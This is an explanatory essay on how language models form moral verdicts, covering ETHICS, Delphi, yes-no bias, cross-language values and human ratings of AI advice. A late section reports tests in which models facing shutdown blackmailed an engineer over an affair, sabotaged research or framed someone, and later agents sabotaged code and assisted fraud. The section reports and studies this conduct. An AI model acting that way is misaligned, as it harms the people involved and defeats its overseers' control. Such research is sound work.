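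Ataee and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of sentences like this, with a French translation of the first, and asked them to choose between two translations of the second. One prompt only stated the task, while another told the model to work step by step, including finding what the pronoun referred to. With the same system prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the final test rose from 92 per cent with the first prompt to 97 per cent with the second. A conventional translation model scored 64 per cent.

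The researchers conclude that reasoning mostly helps models that are already good, which they call a "wise get wiser" effect. Their pronoun results only partly support this. GPT-4 started higher than GPT-4o, at 95 per cent, but fell to 88 with the step-by-step prompt. GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 also got worse. The final test had only 100 items, so a few answers can noticeably change a score. The prompt also told the models which steps to take, so GPT-4o's improvement may have come as much from good instructions as from reasoning.

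These models are now old, and recent systems use extra computation in other ways. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry in which a language model translated each passage repeatedly, refining its earlier attempts. Other language models then compared the drafts in pairs and voted for the best. On the 2025 test, this chose better translations than scoring each draft separately. But the method is limited by how well those models judge. If they miss the difference between Egyptian and Standard Arabic, they may pass over the one draft that an Egyptian reader would want.

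## What is a model predicting when it gives a moral verdict?

Unlike a translation, a verdict on Anna has no source sentence to check it against. Someone who enters "Was it wrong of Anna to forget? Answer:" could be asking what text would come next, what most people would say, or whether Anna acted wrongly.

### Three questions in one prompt

For Anna, all three questions may well have the same answer. The answers differ when a majority is mistaken. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) mentions prejudice against Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. Suppose a landlord in one of these places refuses to let a flat to a family because they are Roma, and someone asks whether that was wrong. The figures in the table are invented.

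| Question | Answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What would come next on the town's online forum? | "No", with probability 0.8 | What people post there |
| What would most residents say? | "No", according to 65 per cent of them | A survey |
| Was it wrong? | Yes | Moral argument |

The first two answers differ because the people who post on a forum aren't representative of the town. The first also depends on the document. A good predictor would give "Yes" a much higher probability on a housing charity's website.

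A model with the lowest possible loss on the forum gives "No" a probability of 0.8. If asked to estimate the survey result, it may correctly answer 65 per cent. But the landlord did act wrongly, because being Roma is no reason to deny anyone a home.

A model can still get the third question right, because its training text also contains arguments against discrimination and it could learn to apply them. But the loss rewards the model for predicting where people will use those arguments, whether or not they use them where they should.

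We can keep the three questions apart without settling whether moral questions have answers independent of what people think, which some philosophers deny. Anyone who thinks a majority has ever been wrong about a moral matter, as most people now think about slavery, already distinguishes the third question from the second.

### Moral judgement as labelled text

Researchers need labelled examples to train or test a model on moral judgement. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples in five areas. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, wrote most of them.

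| Area | What the model has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | Red hair is not a reasonable ground for rejecting a job applicant |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits what someone did | Holding a lift door for a stranger is polite |
| Deontology (duties) | Whether an excuse is reasonable, or whether a duty belongs to a role | A teacher should give students feedback but need not cook them dinner |
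| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | Eating a sour apple is better than eating a laundry capsule |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done something | Breaking into a building is wrong |

The team deliberately left out moral dilemmas. Several workers relabelled each example, and the team discarded examples with low agreement. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The team kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent of them agreed. If 70 out of 100 readers voted that Anna was not in the wrong, her story would be excluded.

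The table gives some early scores, in per cent. The hard test uses a filter to reduce the number of examples that a model can solve from superficial cues.

| Model | Commonsense, ordinary test | Commonsense, hard test | All five areas, ordinary test | All five areas, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Average of word vectors | 62.9 | 44.0 | 33.5 | 22.2 |
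| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 73.3 | 66.0 | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 90.4 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 44.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 85.1 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 47.9 |

The averages are low partly because the scoring is strict. In three of the areas, a model gets credit only if it classifies every example in a group of related examples correctly. With four yes-or-no examples in a group, random guessing gets them all right (1/2)⁴ of the time, or about 6 per cent.

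GPT-3 was the only transformer not trained on the ETHICS labels, yet it had the best score on the hard commonsense test. This suggests that it learned something about ordinary moral opinion from predicting text. The comparison may overstate GPT-3's advantage, though, if the filter mainly removed examples that were easy for fine-tuned models.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be, and say it was therefore not obvious in advance that language modelling would provide much knowledge of what ought to be. But the labels in ETHICS are facts about what is, because they record what English-speaking workers from the United States, Canada and Britain agreed on. A high score therefore shows that a model can identify what most people would say. Indian workers matched 93.9 per cent of the commonsense labels, so even these uncontroversial verdicts vary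 somewhat between countries. Removing disputed cases makes the labels a more reliable record of opinion, but it leaves in any cases where nearly everyone agrees and is wrong.

The labels for utilitarianism are even further from moral verdicts. Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on everyone's well-being, whereas the workers ranked situations by how pleasant they would be for one person. One fine-tuned model rated "Everyone on Earth died" above a severe car accident. That is a bad error on any view, but training on the pleasantness of individual experiences did little to teach the model to count the other victims.

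The team also collected about 1,000 stories on which Reddit readers were split, to see whether models were less certain about them. They measured how often a model was less certain about a randomly chosen disputed story than about a randomly chosen clear one. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart would score 50 per cent, and the three models they report scored 56, 58 and 69 per cent. A model trained on agreed verdicts may therefore give a confident answer about Anna even if people are divided.

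*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset modelled on ETHICS, also leaves out examples on which its workers were split.

### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi to give a verdict on almost any situation a user typed in. They started from a version of T5 with 11 billion weights that already specialised in commonsense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from five existing datasets, including ETHICS. Talat and colleagues report that three of the other four datasets drew largely or entirely on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", and that where the datasets described their workers, most were white Americans.

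Delphi was good at adjusting its verdict when a few extra words changed the case. Its output was "It's wrong" for killing a bear, "It's okay" for killing one to save your child and "It's bad" for killing one to please your child. On new examples from the Norm Bank, it gave the correct judgement 92.8 per cent of the time, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. An answer counted as correct if crowd workers accepted it. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, an earlier version of their critique, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure as a majority vote among three workers.

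Jiang and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's low score that developers need to teach models morality explicitly. That conclusion was reasonable at the time, but it rested on comparing a model trained on over a million moral judgements with one that was only prompted. Chat models have since improved greatly without a special dataset of this kind. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher recalls that early systems seemed hopeless at moral questions and that instruction tuning changed this.

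Delphi's public website received more than four million queries, and many users looked for failures. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and that the website carried a disclaimer within days. Delphi also rated spending 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending 15 billion as wasteful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team, who admitted that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts and wrote that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

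These failures differ in kind. Hardly anyone would call 15 million dollars' worth of presents okay, so that answer is a bad prediction of what people would say, as well as a doubtful moral judgement. A racist answer could be an accurate prediction of what some people write. Delphi's answer "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is true but probably not a moral judgement, since the milk harms only the drinker. Talat and colleagues complain that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with medical advice, religious rules and political positions. Better training could fix the bad predictions, but it would not fix the racist answers if the training judgements contained the same prejudice.

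### Averaging and prescribing

Talat and colleagues' main objection would apply even if Delphi had made none of these mistakes. They assume such a system is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards matching the frequencies in its data. At best, then, the model's probabilities equal the results of a poll of the people who supplied the data, taken when they supplied it.

Disagreement can disappear between that poll and the answer a user sees. Suppose 60 people in 100 think Anna acted wrongly. If developers label each case by a majority vote of three randomly chosen people, the label will be "wrong" with probability

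0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

so the vote has already made opinion look a little less divided. A model trained on many such labels should give "wrong" a probability of about 0.65. Greedy decoding then produces "It's wrong" every time, and the user learns nothing about the 40 people who disagreed.

Talat and colleagues contrast this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. They argue that treating morality the same way is a category error, because moral questions, unlike the ox's weight, have no answer that anyone can check. One can share their worry without accepting that claim. Averaging works when people's errors are independent, so that high guesses cancel low ones. Most residents of the town with the landlord make the same error, so asking more of them would not cancel it.

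Talat and colleagues' other main objection is that Delphi presents description as prescription. Jiang and colleagues call the system descriptive, meaning that it models the judgements people make. But "It's okay" tells the user how to regard the landlord, whereas "65 per cent of residents think the landlord did nothing wrong" only describes opinion. Talat and colleagues argue that a system that gives verdicts like "It's okay" is normative whatever its developers intend. They add that conflicting opinions are useful data for describing a population, but that a single moral code derived from them will contradict itself.

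They also point out that societies have changed their moral views through debate, as they did about slavery. A person who gives a verdict can defend it or withdraw it, and others can hold them responsible. No particular crowd worker is responsible for Delphi's answer, and users can't argue with the data. This is a good reason not to let such a system decide anything important by itself. It is a weaker reason not to use one to show people which objections they might face, since people can still argue about those objections among themselves.

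In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues place Delphi within a theory of the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed that ethics could work from the bottom up, by finding patterns in people's judgements of particular cases. In 1971, he added top-down principles of justice. In the combined process, called reflective equilibrium, we sometimes revise a principle because it conflicts with moral common sense, and sometimes reject a common belief because it conflicts with justice. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step that covers only the bottom-up half. They also argue that AI systems already make morally important decisions, such as screening job applications, and that regulation and human supervision can't catch everything. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), adds that millions of people already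 rely on systems such as chatbots when they make decisions.

By appealing to Rawls, the team concedes much of the first objection. Delphi lacks the half of Rawls's method that would reject the residents' view of the landlord, and nothing in its training objective supplies it. Rawls also wanted to start from the considered judgements of competent people, which quick labels for short phrases may not be. As for the second objection, a warning on a website doesn't make "It's okay" a description. Delphi would come closer to doing what the team says it does if it reported how opinion was divided and whose opinions they were.

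### What would count as moral understanding

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing *that* an act is wrong from understanding *why*. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend said so might know that it is wrong without understanding why. On Hills's account, a person who understands can follow an explanation of why the act is wrong, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons. They can also do this in similar cases that differ in some important way.

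A text predictor can easily meet part of this standard, because people write down explanations as well as verdicts. Even a fairly small model might continue "It was wrong of Anna to forget because" with "she had promised". It could have learned the phrase just because it often accompanies stories about promises, much as models can recite the definition of a rhyme scheme they can't follow. The model must also handle similar cases, which is harder to do by recitation. If the neighbour rang on Saturday to say that a cousin would feed the cat after all, the promise would no longer give Anna a reason to go, and both the verdict and the explanation should change.

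On another view, moral judgement depends on feeling. Hume argued that we can examine a wilful murder from every side and find only facts, and that we find its wrongness when we look inside ourselves and notice a feeling of disapproval. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that people usually judge acts by intuition and emotional response. They describe their commonsense task as a difficult kind of sentiment prediction, in which the model predicts whether someone's reaction to an event *would be* positive or negative.

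A model that does this well predicts people's disapproval, but it may not disapprove of anything itself. If moral judgement consists of feelings like disapproval, a system without them can at most report what people would feel, like a colour-blind person who has learned which berries others call red. If feelings are instead the way people happen to notice harm and unfairness, a system might notice these things in another way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence in the strong sense that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A model could score better on ETHICS without gaining any of the three, because the test requires only labels.

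A less demanding view is that using moral reasons competently is enough. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that older criteria for artificial moral agents assumed that people could inspect how a system worked, which they can't easily do with language models. Brophy proposes ten criteria based on how a system functions, including sensitivity to context. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral competence into five skills that a test can score separately: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying what reasons they provide, combining them into a coherent judgement and recognising when more information is needed. In Anna's case, a model should mention the promise and the hungry cat, and might ask whether something serious had made her forget. Kilov and colleagues criticise most tests for using stories that already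 highlight the relevant features, which leaves the first skill largely untested.

Recent models do well by this standard. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared models' and people's lists of the considerations a good analysis of a case should cover. The models' lists included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations on the human lists. This overlap is much more informative than agreement on "wrong" or "okay", and it suggests some earlier studies were too pessimistic. But a model can list the right considerations without basing its verdict on them, and a good predictor of text could still produce a list of what people find relevant.

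### Testing competence as well as performance

In 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed ways to test for more than this in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the central difficulty a "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

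Joshua May, a philosopher and one of the paper's authors, told UAB Reporter (2026) that people who speak of models' "moral expertise" assume a capacity nobody can yet test for. Many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist, but this shows only that the AI performs well. Most existing moral test questions are also in models' training text, along with people's comments on the answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions unlike anything in that text. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and very unusual family relationships, so a model can't simply repeat a familiar verdict.

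They also propose changing one detail of a case at a time, since some details should affect the verdict and others should not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The same method would work for Anna's case.

| Change to the story | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
| The cat is grey | No |
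| Anna made the promise on a Tuesday | No |
| The neighbour rang to say that a cousin would feed the cat | Yes |
| Anna was unconscious in hospital all weekend | Yes |

Suppose a test contains 100 stories about promises, and in 90 of them someone breaks a promise without an excuse. A model that answers "wrong" whenever a story contains the word "promised" scores 90 per cent. It gets the other ten wrong, and it gives the same answer to both stories in a matched pair that differs only in whether there is a good excuse. The score measures the model's performance, while the unchanged answers show its lack of competence. Haas and colleagues also want to repeat questions in different wordings and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question.

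Passing such tests would be good evidence that a model responds to reasons, although it would not satisfy someone who thinks judging requires feeling. May does not think current systems are morally competent but allows that future ones might be. The question matters in practice because developers can't test every case in advance. If a hospital used a model to help allocate organs for transplant, the hospital would need some grounds to expect good decisions about patients unlike any in the tests.

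Someone still has to decide which details are relevant in a test of competence. Many of the landlord's neighbours would say the family's ethnicity is relevant, and a test they wrote would penalise a model for ignoring it. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that norms differ between cultures and suggest that tests specific to each culture may need a global effort. Such tests make sense for customs such as what to bring to a funeral. But in the landlord's case, a test based on local opinion would again measure what most people would say.

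## Do models' moral verdicts hold when wording, language or stakes change?

"Did Anna act wrongly?" and "Was what Anna did all right?" are opposite questions about the same act, so a model that answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other. If it answers "no" to both, a user who asks only one won't see the contradiction.

### Answering "no" both ways

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 for such inconsistencies. The first study compared the models with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 problems. Nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The other 13 were moral dilemmas, which set a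 moral rule against the greater good, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

In the dilemmas, the models usually favoured doing nothing. People also tend to prefer harm from inaction to harm from action, which psychologists call omission bias, but the bias was stronger in the models. In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases. Much of the models' apparent altruism may therefore have been a preference for leaving things as they are.

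A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". 404 Media illustrates this with a dilemma in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The table gives invented figures for a model asked the question both ways.

| Question | "Yes" | "No" | Implied chance of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the meeting to help? | 30% | 70% | 30% |
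| Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? | 40% | 60% | 60% |

A consistent model would have the same figure in both rows of the last column. The 30-point gap is the yes–no bias, and the average, 45 per cent, is a better estimate of how far the model favours helping. With greedy decoding, this model answers "no" to both questions, so it advises one user to stay and another to leave.

Omission bias needs a different test. Suppose the meeting hasn't started and the roommate is sitting next to you, so that helping means staying where you are. If the model's average chance of helping rises from 45 to 95 per cent, the change may be due to which option requires action. (The new version also changes the story a little, since missing the start of a meeting may be less rude than walking out of one.)

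The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum that also supplied stories for ETHICS. The answers of its 491 human participants shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points when the question changed from doing something to not doing it. The four models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases strongly. The base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. So learning to predict text doesn't seem to have caused the biases, and further training doesn't always add them. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. But this evidence comes from only one family of models, and lacking the biases doesn't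 show good judgement, since a model that answered at random would also lack them.

The preference for "no" extends beyond moral questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey questions and found that they tend to answer "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. When English questions offered "yes" and "no" instead of the neutral letters A and B, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

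### Clear cases and close ones

Inconsistency matters less if it occurs only where the right answer is unclear. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested 28 models on 687 clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They measured how likely a model was to choose each of two actions, how uncertain it was and how consistent its choices were.

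Uncertainty is easy to confuse with inconsistency. Suppose one model chooses the lie half the time under every wording, while another always chooses it under one wording and never under a second. Both average 50 per cent, but the first model is uncertain about the case, whereas the second changes its verdict with the wording.

Most models chose the commonsense action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. But some looked uncertain even in clear cases because their answers changed with the wording, and some had definite preferences in ambiguous cases.

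Even the same wording can produce opposite advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports asking two models 1,000 times each about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Of GPT-4o's answers, 41.5 per cent advised pulling the lever and 30.7 per cent advised against it. If two people ask independently, the chance that they get opposite advice is 2 × 0.415 × 0.307, or about 25 per cent.

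In the lever dilemma, the reasoning model o1-mini was more consistent than GPT-4o, saying "yes" 99.2 per cent of the time. It was less consistent in the footbridge dilemma, where saving the group requires pushing a man to his death. There it said "yes" in 40.1 per cent of its replies, said "no" in 19.4 per cent and declined to answer in 33.1 per cent, while GPT-4o said "no" 89 per cent of the time and never said "yes".

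In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choices. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld, because how the options were presented had affected the results.

### Separating the verdict from the format

When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", it may be giving a verdict, or favouring the word "yes" or the option listed first. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these influences in ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang swapped "approve" for "oppose", reversed the order of the options, and replaced the words "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

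The bias for a pair of reversed questions is

b = p₊ − p₋

where p₊ is the probability that the model endorses an action when doing so takes a "yes", and p₋ is the probability when it takes a "no". In the roommate example, b is 0.30 − 0.60, or −0.30. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the average was −0.91, which means that it answered "no" to nearly everything. (Huang could not score all of its replies.) The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the order of the options for −0.21, because the model favoured whichever came last. Putting "no" first would therefore reduce the bias to −0.70 + 0.21, or −0.49. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for rejecting actions, so it was the word that attracted it. Turning on reasoning removed most of the bias.

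GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. Its bias was only −0.08 in the ordinary yes–no test, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a bias of +0.42. More reasoning lowered this to +0.22. But when Huang reversed the question by rewriting all of it, as Cheung and colleagues had, instead of swapping one verb, the bias with neutral labels fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. "Approve" and "oppose" also aren't perfect opposites, since someone who is torn might sensibly say "no" to both. That could justify the answers of some models that favoured "no", but it hardly justifies saying "yes" to both.

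The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was almost undecided. To see why, suppose the model chooses an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x measures how strongly it leans towards the action, and a change of wording adds 1 to x. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 if x starts at 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.993 if x starts at 4. The same change of wording is therefore likely to change the answer only when the model is almost undecided to begin with.

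Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a definite decision in 97.5 per cent of the replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same one. The decisions also agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of each action, with a typical correlation of 0.87. These models therefore had fairly stable positions on most dilemmas, and a yes–no question was a poor way to measure them. The yes–no bias looks more like the surface form competition that distorts multiple-choice tests than like moral confusion. It still affects the answers people get when they ask chatbots yes–no questions, as many do.

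A model's verdicts can be stable on each case and still be inconsistent across cases. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tested whether models could apply one school of moral thought coherently to closely related cases, and found inconsistency rates of up to 78 per cent, though that figure comes from the most extreme setting and the study used only a small number of scenarios. Rewording a question to cancel out a model's preference for "no" would not solve this problem, because the conflict is between verdicts on different cases.

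### The same question in other languages

Translating a moral question changes its wording more than any of these experiments did. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, took 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study that ask people to rate how justifiable they find things like divorce or tax evasion, from 1 to 10. They asked GPT-4o mini each question ten times in each language of the original surveys and averaged the answers. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the answers by the number of respondents who had used each language, so Canada's score is 77 per cent English and 23 per cent French.

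The distance between two countries is

d = √(average of (a_i − b_i)²)

where a_i and b_i are their scores on question i. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that people in one country give divorce 8 and euthanasia 6, while people in another give them 4 and 3. The distance is √((16 + 9)/2), or 3.5. If the model's answers in the two languages are 7 and 5 against 6 and 4, the distance falls to 1, and most of the difference between the countries has disappeared.

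The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but they did not reproduce the differences in opinion between countries. They matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between Western countries and the rest of the world tended to be smaller in the model's answers than in actual local opinion, while differences within each group tended to be slightly larger.

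The pattern depended on the subject. GPT-4o mini condemned benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax evasion and bribery in nearly every language, and more severely than people did. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around values typical of the West. The paper is inconsistent about whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than people elsewhere. People almost everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers on it were often more permissive and varied more between countries.

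Part of the flattening comes from the method, because the surveys in Argentina, Mexico and Peru were all in Spanish, so the model gets the same score for all three however much the countries' answers differ. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may do better.

A model asked whether taking bribes can be justified should give the same answer in Polish as in any other language, and one asked what most Poles think about bribes should report Polish opinion whatever the language. GPT-4o mini met neither standard, because its answers changed with the language without reliably following local opinion. Models also have trouble when the question is explicitly about opinion. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which they tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere.

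### Why people rate the advice so highly

Despite these problems, people often prefer models' moral reasoning to that of other people. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 US adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were wrong or acceptable, without telling them who or what wrote each one. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations above the human ones. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that university undergraduates wrote the human explanations, and argues that GPT-4's were rated higher because of their style.

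*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", his *New York Times* column. The 900 raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder reports that nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly.

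These ratings are good evidence that a model can write moral advice that people find reasonable. Advice that ignored obvious considerations or recommended something cruel would presumably have scored badly. The ratings also matter because people are more likely to follow advice they trust.

A rater who sees only one reply can't tell how the model would have answered if the question had been put the other way round. In the trolley problem, GPT-4o could write a thoughtful case for pulling the lever and an equally thoughtful case against it, and both might get high marks. Ratings also don't establish whether advice is correct. In a town where most residents approve of a landlord's refusal to let a flat to a Roma family, advice that supported the landlord might well get the higher score.

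Chat models can also be expected to get high ratings because RLHF trains them to earn similar ones. Cheung and colleagues found the biases they reported in a chat model but not in its base model, so training of this general kind can make a model agreeable to its users but less consistent.

### From verdicts to conduct

A model might give Anna excellent advice about promises and still fail to feed the cat if the model controlled an automatic feeder. Developers increasingly use models as agents that send emails and change files, so it matters whether models that give good moral verdicts also act on them.

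In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested models in fictional situations where an agent can reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another, it can sabotage research, and in the third, it can frame someone for a crime. The models had finished their first stage of training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned about it during that stage.

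Sometimes a model identified the moral problem and went ahead anyway. In one example, it wrote that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, called this a grey area, and decided that its assigned goal was more important. Mentioning blackmail would earn credit on a test of moral reasoning, even though it didn't stop the model from acting.

The team trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and measured how often each misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

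| What the model trained on | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those examples | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, without a final rewrite | 19% |
| The same kind of advice, rewritten to fit Claude's constitution | 1% or less |

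The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In the advice conversations, the user faces a dilemma and the model only comments on it. Training on these conversations still changed how the model acted when it faced a dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens of advice matched the effect of training on about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, whereas training directly on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

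Verdicts and conduct are therefore connected, at least in these models, but practice in giving advice wasn't enough (fifth row). Only the rewritten advice had a large effect. Kutasov and colleagues think it worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The experiment doesn't show that researchers can predict a model's conduct from its verdicts. To test that, they would have to compare the two across many models and situations.

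A model's conduct, like its verdicts, can depend on irrelevant details. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it with a badly behaved AI, as science fiction might. If they are right, post-training attached good conduct partly to a character, and outside that character the model falls back on what it learned from predicting text.

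Later models still misbehave in some tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe cases in which leading models acting as agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud. These models probably would not have called fraud acceptable if asked directly.

Training that stops one kind of misbehaviour may not prevent others. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the tests, the model almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model on which Anthropic used the newer methods. They were surprised that the advice training succeeded. Several of the many datasets they tried barely helped, and they say they don't fully understand why the best ones worked.

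## Which errors come from the prediction objective itself?

Chat models' tendency to answer "no" to both a moral question and its opposite probably comes from post-training, and poor translation into Tamil or Khmer is associated with a shortage of text in those languages. To attribute an error to the prediction objective, we need to explain why a good predictor of text, or a network being trained to become one, would make it. Researchers have offered such explanations for several failures, some more convincing than others.

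### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) identify the problem a system developed to solve, then predict where it will struggle with other problems. They compare this to linking people's back pain to walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs. Language models developed by predicting internet text, so the researchers expected them to do worse when a task is rare in such text, when the right answer is an improbable string of words and, to a lesser extent, when the input is improbable. They expected this even for tasks where probability has nothing to do with the right answer.

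Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. The cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "chanted" into "punagrq". Only one message fits the coded letters, and a person who knows the rule can decode nonsense as easily as news. A model that predicts the message from the coded text should behave as if it were using Bayes' rule:

p(message | code) ∝ p(code | message) × p(message)

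The first factor on the right measures how well a message fits the coded letters, and the second how common the message is as text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong message, so the second makes no difference. But a network learns the cipher imperfectly. In one test, GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" in a message about names being "chanted for security reasons". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model estimates the first factor at 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 for "changed", and "changed" is 100 times as common in such a sentence. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so "changed" gets 69 per cent of the probability.

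McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. They made improbable sentences by replacing some words in news sentences and then shuffling the word order, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

| What varies | Task | Accuracy when it is probable or common | Accuracy when it is improbable or rare |
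|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |
| The task | Putting English into Pig Latin, in a common or a rare variety | 42% | 23% |

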